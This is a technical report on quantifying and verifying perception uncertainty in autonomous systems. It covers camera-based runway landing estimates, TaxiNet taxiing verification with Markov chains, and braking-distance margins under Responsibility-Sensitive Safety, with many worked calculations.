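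These figures are in pixels of the full camera image. Valentin and colleagues cropped each image to 224 × 224 pixels around the runway. When the runway did not fit, they halved the resolution until it did. After halving, an error of 0.8 pixels in the crop corresponds to 1.6 pixels or more in the full image.

With several points and directions, the calculation needs matrices. Let J be the matrix that states how far each image coordinate moves when the aircraft moves by one metre in each direction. If Σ_image is the covariance matrix of the image points, the covariance matrix of the position is approximately

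Σ_position = (Jᵀ Σ_image⁻¹ J)⁻¹.

This method treats the geometry as linear near the estimated position. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compared it with two methods that draw many random samples. The linear method was about a hundred times faster and usually well calibrated, but overconfident in some scenarios.

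The linear approximation can fail for distance estimates. At 10 km, the runway in the example is about 37 pixels wide. For a width error of 4 pixels, the linear formula gives a distance error of 1,088 m in either direction. The exact error is 1,221 m if the runway looks too narrow and 981 m if it looks too wide (own calculation).

In the Airbus tests, the position uncertainties were also less well calibrated than the image uncertainties they were calculated from. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation at long range and to small errors in the camera's assumed lens properties and mounting. Better image uncertainties cannot correct a badly measured mounting angle, so they conclude that engineers would have to calibrate the whole chain from image to position.

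### What a Kalman filter does with the variance

A Kalman filter combines a series of measurements into a running estimate. Between images, it moves the estimated position forward using the aircraft's motion and increases the estimate's variance P, because the motion is not known exactly. When the camera supplies a new position with variance R, the filter calculates the weight

K = P/(P + R)

and moves its estimate by K times the difference between the new position and the old estimate. The variance then falls to (1 − K)P.

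Suppose, with invented numbers, that the running estimate has a standard deviation of 2 m and the new measurement one of 5 m, so that P = 4 and R = 25. The weight is then 4/29, or 0.14, and a 20 m error in the new measurement moves the estimate by 2.8 m. If the network had wrongly predicted a standard deviation of 1 m for that measurement, the weight would be 0.8, the estimate would move by 16 m, and the estimate's calculated standard deviation would fall to 0.9 m. A predicted variance that is too small therefore increases the error in the estimate and makes the estimate look more accurate than it is.

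Engineers often give the filter's measurement noise covariance, R, a single fixed value. Valentin and colleagues (2024) instead calculated it for each image, so that a blurred image would count for less than a sharp one. In one runway approach, the filter halved the spread of the predicted positions, and each coordinate remained calibrated.

This works only if the predicted variance rises when the image gets worse. Klushyn and colleagues tested their network on a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, which differed from the training data. The network failed on several images, and its predicted covariances did not consistently reflect the failures. They warn that a filter would give such measurements too much weight. Fog hides part of the runway, which creates aleatory uncertainty for that camera, but a network that has not learned how fog affects its accuracy also has epistemic uncertainty.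 Training on foggy approaches could teach it to predict a larger σ in fog, but could not recover the hidden part of the runway.

### Errors that persist from image to image

Take a camera whose position error has a standard deviation of 5 m per image. If the errors in 25 images are independent, the standard deviation of their average is

5/√25 = 1 m.

If the errors in every pair of images have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for averaging sensors from the pedestrian case gives

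5 × √((1 + 24 × 0.2)/25) ≈ 2.4 m.

More images hardly help, because the standard deviation of the averaged error never falls below 5 × √0.2, or 2.2 m. With this correlation, each error can be treated as the sum of a part that is identical in all 25 images, with a standard deviation of 2.2 m, and an independent part, with a standard deviation of 4.5 m, and averaging shrinks only the independent part.

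A standard Kalman filter assumes independent errors and would calculate 1 m in both cases. If the landing can tolerate an error of 5 m, a standard deviation of 1 m implies that the error exceeds this about once in 1.7 million cases. With a standard deviation of 2.4 m, it happens about once in 26. (This assumes normal distributions and is the author's own arithmetic, as are the next figures.)

The standard deviation of the average also depends on how long the correlation lasts. If errors in neighbouring images have a correlation of 0.2 that fades quickly (0.04 two images apart, 0.008 three apart), the average of 25 images has a standard deviation of 1.2 m. With a correlation of 0.9 that fades in the same way, the standard deviation is 3.5 m, though a longer series would eventually reduce it. Averaging more images does not reduce a constant bias, such as one from a camera mounted at a slightly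 wrong angle, because the bias lasts for the whole approach and the next one.

In 2024, Valentin and colleagues noted that a vision network which delivers measurements at a high rate typically violates the filter's assumption. The first of two remedies they mentioned is to use only images far enough apart in time. If neighbouring images have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.1 after 22 images. At 30 images a second, collecting 25 images with that spacing takes almost 18 seconds. In that time, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 1.2 km and may have nearly finished landing.

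The second remedy is a filter that models correlated noise, for example by estimating a slowly changing camera bias along with the position. With camera data alone, the filter cannot distinguish a constant 2 m bias from an aircraft that really is 2 m to the left, so it also needs another type of sensor. The Airbus design combines the camera with satellite navigation, radio guidance from the ground, inertial sensors and a radio altimeter.

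Klushyn and colleagues also calculate each position from a single image, without smoothing or tracking the runway corners over time, because their filter assumes measurements that are uncorrelated in time. This prevents the software from adding correlation of its own, but does not remove the correlation caused by fog, a dirty lens or a wrong mounting angle.

### Rejecting a bad measurement

The Airbus system also drops individual points with a large predicted uncertainty, which can help keep bad measurements out of the filter. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with labelled body joints, the threshold kept about 83% to 84% of the points. Dropping uncertain points also improved calibration on the landing images. The threshold cannot remove a badly wrong point with a small predicted uncertainty, like those the fog might produce.

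Geometry can be used to check the network's output without relying on the network to detect its own failures. Satellite navigation receivers use such a check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver with signals from more satellites than it needs can test whether they all agree on one position. Valentin and colleagues applied the same idea to runway corners in 2025. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check.

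The system first finds the position and orientation that fit the corners best. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there and measures the differences in units of the predicted σ. If the errors are normal and σ is correct, the sum of the squared differences follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A sum above 23 would then occur by chance only once in 100,000 images (the author's own calculation), so the system can treat it as a fault. (The pseudocode in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round and would reject the measurements that fit best.)

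In the validation images, the sums closely followed the expected distribution. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a common failure in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The sums for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. Valentin and colleagues give no rate of missed faults and tested only this one size of error. Even if the check had caught it in all 1,261 images, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.24%. Aravantinos and Schlicht write that a mechanism that uses uncertainty to detect faults needs a measured detection rate, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage.

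Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when the correlation is perfect. If every corner shifts by the same amount, a slightly different aircraft orientation may explain the shift, leaving almost no difference to detect.

They also argue that slightly too large a σ is safer because it keeps the check sensitive. But a larger σ makes this check less sensitive, as their own explanation a few sentences earlier implies. Increasing σ by 20% divides the sum of squares by 1.44, so more faults pass. A larger σ is still cautious for the filter, which then gives the camera less weight. Engineers therefore have to get σ right and cannot simply increase it until the system seems safe.

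Combining the two kinds of rejection also has a drawback. Dropping one uncertain corner out of four leaves six coordinates for six unknowns, with no spare coordinates for the geometric check.

### Protection levels

A position can be inaccurate even when a check finds no fault, so satellite navigation also uses a protection level. This is a distance set so that the true error has only a stated small probability of exceeding it without the system raising an alarm. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the largest error acceptable for the operation, the crew or autopilot must use another source of navigation, even if the camera's position is correct.

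Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived protection levels for a camera that finds runway corners. They distinguish ordinary noise, which σ describes, from faults, such as a corner that the network has confused with another feature. For each direction, the protection level is

PL = g × λ + k × σ_position.

The first term covers a fault that the geometric check misses. In it, g is the number of metres the position moves per unit of disagreement between the corners, for the worst direction of fault. The factor λ is the disagreement at which the probability of the check missing the fault equals the maximum the risk budget allows. A fault that moves the position a long way while the corners still nearly agree has a large g and dominates the result. The second term covers noise, and k is about 4.6 if noise is assigned half of a total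 risk budget of 10⁻⁵.

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with independent errors of 1 pixel in each coordinate. At a distance of 2 km, the protection levels were more than 700 m along the runway and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically, so even the smallest was about half the runway's width. When they treated the aircraft's orientation as known, for example from inertial sensors, the levels fell to less than 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. The improvement is so large because some changes in position are hard to distinguish from changes in orientation in the camera image. When the runway is almost straight ahead, moving closer to it and tilting the nose shift the image in nearly the same way.

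The smaller protection levels are correct only if the assumed orientation is correct. With the simulated camera, an error of 0.05° in the assumed heading shifts the sideways position by about 2.1 m at 2 km (the author's own estimate). This shift is most of the 2.5 m protection level, which includes no allowance for it. If the heading error persists, the filter cannot average the shift out.

Finding more points on the runway also helps. At 1 km, with the orientation unknown, increasing the number of points from 4 to 30 reduced the level along the runway from over 400 m to less than 26 m. The simulation gave each point an independent error, but haze or motion blur would shift the detected positions of many neighbouring points together, so 30 real points would probably help less.

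The weakest input is the probability of a fault. Satellite operators have long records of faults, but nobody has comparable records for these networks. Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume that each corner is faulty with probability 0.0001, independently of the others. Confirming this value at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent corners without a fault, and the LARD validation images contain only 5,044 corners.

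With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time. At the assumed rate, the probability that two or more corners are faulty is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible compared with the budget of 10⁻⁵. If the rate were 0.0013, these double faults alone would use up the budget. Shared causes could use it up even at the assumed rate, if one fault in 40 affected two corners instead of one. (These calculations are this report's own.) In 2025, Valentin and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind, which misplaces the far end of the runway and therefore both far corners. Their check detected it, but a protection level based on single faults does not cover it. Covering two faulty points at once requires at least five points and leads to larger protection levels.

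The budget also applies to a single position estimate. A 60-second approach with 30 estimates a second produces 1,800 estimates, and the error in each could exceed the protection level. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one excess could reach 1.8%. When errors persist from one image to the next, the excesses cluster and fewer approaches contain one, but an excess that lasts several seconds is far more dangerous than one in a single image.

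### Calibration and one error in 10 million

Calibration tests mostly examine errors of ordinary size, while a protection level depends on very rare ones. Suppose the error may exceed its limit only once in 10 million estimates, the same order as the hourly objective for assurance level B in the runway-sign case. For a normal distribution, the limit must then be 5.33 standard deviations from the estimate. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the predicted σ, the limit is only 4.44 standard deviations away, and the error exceeds it about 90 times as often as intended. The same mistake looks modest for ordinary errors, because an interval meant to contain 95% of errors still contains about 90%.

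A small share of bad images can do more damage and be almost invisible in a calibration test. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 m in 99.9% of images and 10 m in the other 0.1%, and that the network predicts 1 m for all of them. (The example is the author's own.)

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Errors within 1.96 m | 95.00% | 94.92% |
| Errors beyond 5.33 m | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,700 |
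| Limit exceeded once in 10 million images | 5.33 m | 39 m |

A test on 1,261 independent images has a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is too large to detect the difference in the first row. But large errors are almost 6,000 times as common as predicted.

Such heavy-tailed errors do occur. For the larger of the two older networks that Klushyn and colleagues tested on COCO, the share of errors inside the predicted regions differed from the intended share by 6.0 percentage points on average when they assumed a normal distribution. With a Student-t distribution, which allows more large errors, the difference was only 0.2 points. Rescaling σ for the normal distribution had improved the predicted variances but increased this difference from 2.5 to 6.0 points.

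On the landing images, the normal distribution fitted much better. Klushyn and colleagues think this is because runways vary less in shape and are less often hidden than human bodies. But their coverage measure compares levels from 1% to 99%, so an error that occurs once in 10 million images has practically no effect on it. Their evaluation also includes only objects that the network found reasonably well, because a complete failure has no meaningful pixel error. The safety assessment therefore needs a separate probability for the worst failures.

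Testing the rare errors directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million independent images with no error larger than the protection level. The Airbus dataset is very large for this field, with more than a million real images, but successive images from the same approach are not independent. The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail, which makes the protection level depend on that assumption. Bruvik and colleagues are right to add a separate term for faults, because rescaling a normal distribution cannot describe the error from placing a runway corner on the wrong marking.

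### What a wrong separation does to the filter

A filter would benefit from a network that predicted two variances, one for noise that averages out and one for errors that persist. Separate estimates of aleatory and epistemic variance may not provide this, because the two rose and fell almost together in the experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues mentioned at the beginning. Klushyn and colleagues do not try to separate them, and their predicted variance includes both ambiguity in the labels and the network's systematic errors on familiar kinds of image.

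The earlier example shows the consequences of separating the variance incorrectly. The total variance per image is 25 m², of which 20 m² is independent noise and 5 m² is common to all images.

| Variance treated as common to all images | Calculated standard deviation after 25 images | Calculated chance of an error above 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 5 m² (correct) | 2.4 m | 1 in 26 |
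| All 25 m² | 5.0 m | 1 in 3 |

If the network wrongly labels the common part as noise, the filter's estimate looks far safer than it is. If it labels the noise as common, the system will reject landings that it could have completed more safely than the calculation suggests. (The table is the author's own arithmetic.)

The filter needs an estimate of how long an error lasts, which even a perfect separation into aleatory and epistemic uncertainty would not provide. Fog that hides the far end of the runway causes aleatory uncertainty for the camera, but it can produce the same error for a whole approach. An epistemic error can change from one image to the next, for instance when the network switches between two runway markings as the aircraft moves.

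Engineers can measure this without relying on the network to separate anything. They can record complete approaches with an accurate reference position, for example from the differential GPS that Klushyn and colleagues used, and calculate the correlation between errors one image, one second and ten seconds apart. Each approach supplies hundreds of images but only one example of an error that lasts from beginning to end. With 100 independent approaches, engineers would know the standard deviation of such errors to within about 7% (one standard error, if the errors are normally distributed). The approaches would have to include different airports, aircraft and weather, because a camera mounted at the wrong angle on the only test aircraft would produce the same bias in every approach.

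## Camera-guided taxiing: errors that change what the camera sees next

Fog or a crooked camera can give a landing system the same error in many images. When a network steers, its errors are also connected because a wrong reading turns the aircraft, and the camera then takes the next image from a different place, where the network may be more or less accurate. The average error rate over a set of test images therefore does not give the probability of an accident.

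Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses one camera image to estimate the aircraft's offset (its distance in metres left or right of the line) and its heading (the angle between the aircraft and the line). A controller uses these two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

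### Two wrong readings in a row

In an example invented for this report, one wrong reading only makes the aircraft swerve, but two in a row take it off the taxiway, and the network misreads 5% of images. If errors are independent, the probability that the network misreads both images in a given consecutive pair is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the probability of an error right after another error is 0.8, the probability of misreading both is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, 16 times as high.

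The risk for a whole journey rises by less, because persistent errors come in runs of five on average and one run contains several bad pairs. Over 100 images, the chance of at least one bad pair is 21% with independent errors and 58% with persistent ones.

Glare could explain the 0.8, but so could the swerve, if the network misreads 80% of images taken from where the first error puts the aircraft. A test that used only images from the centre line would show an error rate of 5% and would not reveal this problem.

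### From test images to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, showed how to include this feedback without modelling the camera or the network's internals. They divided the offset into five classes, each 3.2 m wide (far left, left, centre, right and far right), and the heading into three (left, straight and right), with the limits at about 12°. Together these give 15 states in which the aircraft is still safe.

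They then take 11,108 labelled test images and count how often TaxiNet reads each true class as each other class. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives these probabilities for the heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (2,101 images) | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight (7,035 images) | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
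| Right (1,972 images) | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages include both aleatory uncertainty, since the same position looks different in sun, shade or rain, and errors that a better network would avoid.

Simple rules describe the controller and the aircraft. For example, if TaxiNet reads "centre, heading left", the controller turns right. If the aircraft was really heading straight along the centre line, this turn puts it in the state "right, heading right". The probability of moving from one state to another is then

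P(s → s′) = Σ P(reading | s), summed over the readings that make the controller steer from s to s′.

These are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, the type of model that Gleirscher and colleagues used for the channels of their obstacle detector. The state is the aircraft's position, so the chain accounts for how an error affects the next image. A model checker then adds up the probabilities of all sequences of states that end off the taxiway or beyond 35°. For about 30 control steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

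### How the aircraft leaves the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues present their results as graphs. The values below are the author's own calculations from the model code they published. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, can leave the taxiway in three control steps at the earliest, and nearly always does so on the right:

| True state | Both readings correct | Steering takes the aircraft further right |
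|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | 57% | 26.6% |
| Right, heading right | 34% | 19.9% |
| Far right, heading right | 18% | 17.2% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091. Leaving on the left in three steps is about 160 times less likely, because TaxiNet nearly always recognises a left heading. The camera's position may explain this difference.

TaxiNet's readings become much less accurate as the aircraft drifts away from the line, probably because most of its training images came from aircraft that were following the line. But the chance of steering further out falls, because many wrong readings still lead to the right action. On the far left, TaxiNet reads the offset correctly in only 25% of images, but it reads another 36% as "left", and the controller responds the same way to "left" and "far left". An engineer who ignored the feedback and cubed the 26.6%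 from the centre line would get 0.019, about twice the correct result. With another network or controller, the same shortcut could just as easily give too low a figure.

The aircraft can also fail by turning too far, with a probability of 0.017 within three steps. In the model, it reaches one of the two limits after 46 steps on average. Nobody could certify such a system, but the method would work the same way for a better network.

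### Limited test data

The probabilities in the chain are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also used FACT, a tool that turns the counts in the confusion matrices into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but only for three control steps, because longer runs did not finish within two hours.

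The sampling error is fairly small. If the images are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.008 to 0.010 for the estimate of 0.0091 (author's own calculation). FACT's intervals are meant to be conservative.

None of the 398 far-left images produced the reading "right" or "far right", and the chain treats these readings as impossible. However, the 95% upper bound on their probability is 0.75%. If that were the true value, an aircraft on the far left and heading left would leave the taxiway at the next step with a probability of 2.3% instead of 1.6%. To speed up the calculation, Păsăreanu and colleagues left readings that never occurred in the test out of the FACT analysis. They found that this made very little difference, but they could check it only for the heading limit and two control steps.

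### A check that rejects doubtful readings

TaxiNet's internal values can indicate that a reading is probably wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 5,554 separate images to look for patterns in these values that occurred only when the offset was wrong by more than 1 m or the heading by more than 5°. One pattern matched 755 images, all of which TaxiNet misread. If an image matches one of the selected patterns during operation, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

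The check rejected 17.9% of the test images. On the rest, the share of correct heading readings rose from 70% to 76%, and the share of correct offset readings from 62% to 66%. These are modest gains, but the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps falls from 0.0091 to 0.0040, because an excursion takes three harmful steering decisions and the check makes each of them less likely. The average time until either failure rises from 46 steps to 87. (The probabilities and times are again recalculated from the published model.)

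The model probably makes the check look better than it is, because it assumes that each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, although consecutive images show almost the same scene. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row, and so of an abort, is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. If another rejection followed a rejection with probability 0.8, the system would abort on 2.4% of control steps (the author's own example). The similarity between images also means that one that passes on the second attempt may be hardly better than the rejected one.

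### Coarse position classes

In the chain, one wrong turn moves the aircraft into the next class, and three steps can take it from the centre line to the edge. Whether this is realistic depends on the length of a step, which Păsăreanu and colleagues do not specify. In a later version of the benchmark, the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and the controller updates the steering once per second. Three steps then cover 15 m, and moving 8 m sideways in that distance would require an average heading of 32° over all three steps. The chain therefore exaggerates how quickly the aircraft can reach the edge. It also leaves out slow drift, since an aircraft with a heading of 10° counts as "straight" and stays in its class, although at 5 m/s it moves sideways by almost 0.9 m every second (own calculation).

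The chain also simplifies by treating errors in offset and heading as independent. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, counted the two together. With all images pooled, their probability of failure within 40 steps is 0.307, whereas the 2023 model gives about 0.6 (the author's own estimate). Other differences between the two models may contribute to the gap, but the simplification could matter a good deal.

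*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) works with exact positions. It uses conformal prediction to find a limit on the network's error that holds with a stated confidence. The limit differs between regions and is tighter where the network works well. A separate program then calculates every position the system could reach with errors within these limits. If all of those positions are safe and the confidence covers the whole run, the system is safe with at least that confidence. In tests on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the method gave much smaller sets of reachable positions than limits that depend only on time. A follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), chooses the regions automatically to make the limits as tight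 as possible.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a small network that generates an image of the scene for any position and any conditions, such as lighting, within fixed ranges. They try to prove that the system stays safe even if the conditions change in the worst possible way at every step. Such a proof also covers glare that lasts the whole journey, as long as the glare is within the ranges. However, it gives no probability and applies only to the generated images.

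Akinwande and colleagues tested only how closely the artificial taxiing images match the simulator's, because others had already verified the taxiing benchmark. They tried the full procedure on emergency braking, with 10,000 small sets of starting speeds and distances. With grey images from an older image generator, they proved 6,536 sets safe and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. With their own model and colour images, they proved 4,677 safe, found unsafe runs in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. A taxiing controller that works from images remains a test problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Competitors have to show that the network's output stays close to a simpler approximation, which does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

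### Errors that outlast a change of position

The Markov chain assumes that the probability of a misreading depends only on the aircraft's current position. It draws new light and weather conditions at every step, although real conditions barely change between two images.

Watson and colleagues therefore divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a chain for each. TaxiNet identifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

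| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 0.307 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the correct value for a bright journey and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. It is closer to the average over many journeys. The heading accuracies imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of journeys were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, the average would be about 0.33 (own calculation). The difference is small because failures are so common here that persistence can add few more, so it does not show that persistence is harmless in general. In the runway-sign example, where glare affected one approach in a thousand, persistence multiplied the risk by more than 20.

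An operator may not know when the light will change. Watson and colleagues prove a bound for any order of bright and dark periods. If the probability of failure in one period is at most ε in either light, and surviving a period always leaves the aircraft in a condition where this still holds, then the probability of failure over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For TaxiNet, they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives 0.52 for two periods and 0.67 for three. With only bright periods and a good enough starting position, ε can be 0.01, which gives 0.096 for ten periods. They warn against taking the absolute values too seriously because their model is so simplified.

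Within each lighting condition, the chain still assumes that errors are linked only through position, so a dirty lens or a worn stretch of centre line would violate the assumption again. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in mobile robots, which are likely to overlook a hazard again if they have just overlooked it. The method reserves part of the allowed risk for the worst surroundings, where detection may fail completely, and uses a deliberately low detection probability for all other surroundings. This gives an upper limit on the probability of entering an unsafe area, but the limit depends on engineers choosing both the reserved risk and the detection probability cautiously enough.

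### Test images that match operation

A chain built from images of one airport may not apply to another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each transition probability with an interval wide enough to allow for the limited test data. A model checker then finds β, the highest probability of failure possible for any values within the intervals. Engineers collect data at the new airport and use Bayes' rule to calculate 1 − γ, the probability that the true transition probabilities there lie within the intervals.

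The result gives a confidence level and an upper bound on failures, such as "with 90% confidence, at most 2% of runs fail" (an invented example with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.02). Wider intervals make the new airport more likely to fit the model, but they also raise β. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and the hill-climbing car, where it reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. The method needs data from a new place before the system can rely on the result there, and it also samples the conditions again at every step.

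Even at the same airport, test images can differ from those the aircraft sees while the network is steering. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, encountered this problem with a small simulated robot on a taxiway. Their network uses conformal prediction to return a set of possible positions, and a shield then allows only actions that would be safe from every position in the set. They calibrated the sets on images taken with the robot placed at random. The robot visits different positions when the shield is running, so the sets may contain its true position less often than intended. They suggest repeatedly collecting new images with the shield running and recalibrating, but they have not yet tried it.

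This mismatch affects a confusion matrix less because each true class has its own row, so how often each class appears in the test does not matter. The images within a class still have to be typical. An aircraft drifting outwards enters the "right" class at its inner edge, whereas random placement spreads the test images over the whole 3.2 m.

Scarbro and colleagues also prove a bound. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The proof assumes that the robot's position is always known and that some action is always allowed, so the bound does not cover errors by the network. The bound is also weak. Even at λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, it is 96% for 30 steps. When they modelled the robot with its real error rates, the shield generally reduced failures compared with one that relied on a single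 reading. Larger sets of possible positions reduced failures further but often left the robot with no allowed action. At the highest confidence levels, the robot therefore completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield.

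## Braking distance: adding perception error to a physical margin

A car approaching a stationary obstacle cannot recover the road it has already covered, whereas a taxiing aircraft that drifts off its line can often steer back. The car therefore has to start braking early enough even when its distance measurement is wrong. Engineers allow for this error by adding a safety margin in metres. They have to decide how many metres each source of error needs and count each source exactly once.

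### Stopping distance

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then brakes with constant deceleration b needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2b).

The second term is the average speed while braking, v/2, multiplied by the braking time, v/b. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 30 m before it brakes and 75 m while braking, or 105 m in total. (The worked examples in this section are the author's own unless they name a source.)

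Suppose the error in the measured distance is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m. If the car reacts when it measures 105 m, the obstacle is actually closer than that about half the time. To reduce the chance of a shortfall to 1 in 10,000, the car has to react 7.4 m earlier, or 3.72 standard deviations. This assumes that the normal distribution also holds for rare errors, which is hard to confirm, as the landing case showed.

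Late detection has a larger effect. If the system detects the obstacle half a second late, the car travels another 15 m at full speed before braking. A car that has s metres less than it needs to stop hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2bs), where b is its braking deceleration. This speed is 34 km/h for a shortfall of 7.4 m and 48 km/h for 15 m.

Bad weather can cause such delays. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated scenes in which a parked ambulance partly blocked the view. At night in the rain, the perception system's confidence rose and then fell as the car approached. A car that waits for a stable detection has less distance left to brake each time this happens.

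### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Keeping 105 m behind every moving car would be impractically cautious, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a rule that accounts for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS aims only to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, because no car can avoid every accident that others cause.

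The rule assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. With both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is 31 + 85.3 − 56.3, or about 60 m. If the front car is standing still and a is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary stopping distance. *Hermes Seal* (2026) uses this reduced form for a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph with a reaction time of 1 s, and gets 25.6 m.

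When the gap falls below d, the rear car has to respond as the rule assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a rear car that does this never hits the car in front, because it still has room to stop each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof and proved that the rule is optimal for cars in the same lane.

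The proof depends on its assumptions, so a front car that brakes harder than b_max can still cause a collision. Setting b_max to infinity would remove that risk, but the rule would then treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow to 116 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

They turned to a formal rule because they thought road testing could not demonstrate safety. For a target of one fatality per billion hours, they estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to its software. RSS covers only the car's decisions. For sensing errors, they rely on at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are then enough. Like the claim for the freight train's detectors, this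 one depends on the subsystems not sharing failures.

### Ranges instead of single values

RSS treats the gap and both speeds as exactly known. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020), short for "perceptual uncertainty aware" RSS, removes this assumption. It represents the car's surroundings with ranges or alternatives, such as a gap of 65 to 80 m instead of 72 m, or an object that is "a pedestrian or a cyclist". An action counts as safe only if it is safe in every situation these allow.

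If the ranges contain the true values with 99.99% probability, the chosen action is safe with at least that probability, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains. The real probability can be higher because many errors don't change which actions are safe. For instance, mistaking a standing pedestrian for a slowly walking one may be harmless.

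Czarnecki's slides from about the same time, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, give examples of the requirements that follow. For a car ahead, the system should estimate the distance to within 25 cm and the speed to within 0.5 m/s, with an error probability of 1 in 10,000. The speed requirement is much looser in its effect on the gap. In the 60 m example, overestimating the front car's speed by 0.5 m/s makes the calculated gap 1.9 m too short, more than seven times the permitted distance error.

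For an obstruction in the lane, the example requirement is that the error exceed 5 cm with a probability of at most one in a billion. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation could be at most 8 mm, compared with the 2 m assumed above. Czarnecki concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires. He saw more use for machine learning in anticipating risks further ahead.

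### Margins that change with the conditions

Later work has mostly tried to avoid one large margin everywhere. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) lets engineers choose a risk threshold, which limits the probability that the car keeps less distance than it actually needs. In a simulated motorway merge, changing the threshold traded safety against performance. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Wu and colleagues adapt the RSS parameters because they consider fixed values either unsafe or inefficient in some scenarios.

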